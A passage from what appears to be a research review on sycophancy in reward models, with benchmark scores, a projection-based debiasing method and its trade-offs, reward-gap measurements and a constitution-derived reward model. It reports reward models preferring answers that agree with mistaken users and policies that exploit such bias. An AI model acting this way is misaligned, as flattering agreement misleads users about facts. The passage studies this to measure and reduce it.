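| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 19.5 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8 | 58.3 | 75.6 | 26.5 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8 | 43.1 | 59.6 | 33.6 | 84.0 |
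| DeBERTa | 26.4 | 63.3 | 86.9 | 58.4 | 60.2 |

Higher-scoring reward models tended to be less sycophantic, but with large exceptions. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 10 points higher than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on RewardBench 2, yet it favoured mistaken users' views more often. Sycophancy also varied between subjects, which a single score does not show. Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five on RewardBench 2, favoured 12% of wrong suggestions on PlausibleQA and 51% on school maths.

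When the user suggested the right answer, DeBERTa ranked only 60.2% of the questions correctly, although it had ranked all of them correctly without the suggestion. Some failures may therefore occur because the extra sentence disrupts the model's scoring, rather than because the model defers to the user.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers that agreed with the user and over answers that disagreed, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They replaced each activation vector h with

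h − (p · h) p,

which removes the component along that direction. The same method had reduced length bias and the penalty for expressing uncertainty. For sycophancy, it also removed useful agreement. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time instead of 36.5%. But when the reward model had been wrong and the user was right, the suggestion now corrected it only 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. On GSM8K, AllenAI-Llama-8B became worse in both respects. A sycophancy domain therefore needs pairs in which the user is right as well as pairs in which the user is wrong.

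*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures the size of the reward gap as well as the ranking. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken view, it compares the average reward of 64 agreeing answers with that of 64 correcting ones. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. If the correcting answers are treated as "chosen", these prompts have a negative mean margin, so training on them would tend to encourage agreement.

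Written principles do not always prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a language model judged pairs of answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers fitted a reward model to those judgements as a weighted sum of explicit criteria, and the weight for sycophancy was positive. Because sycophancy had its own criterion, they could see the error and replaced the weight with a penalty. Training with the penalty made three language models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on kinds of text not used in training.

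Such a penalty may also affect other qualities. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that a policy trained to exploit either length bias or sycophancy also shows more of the other, so a developer who corrects one should measure both.
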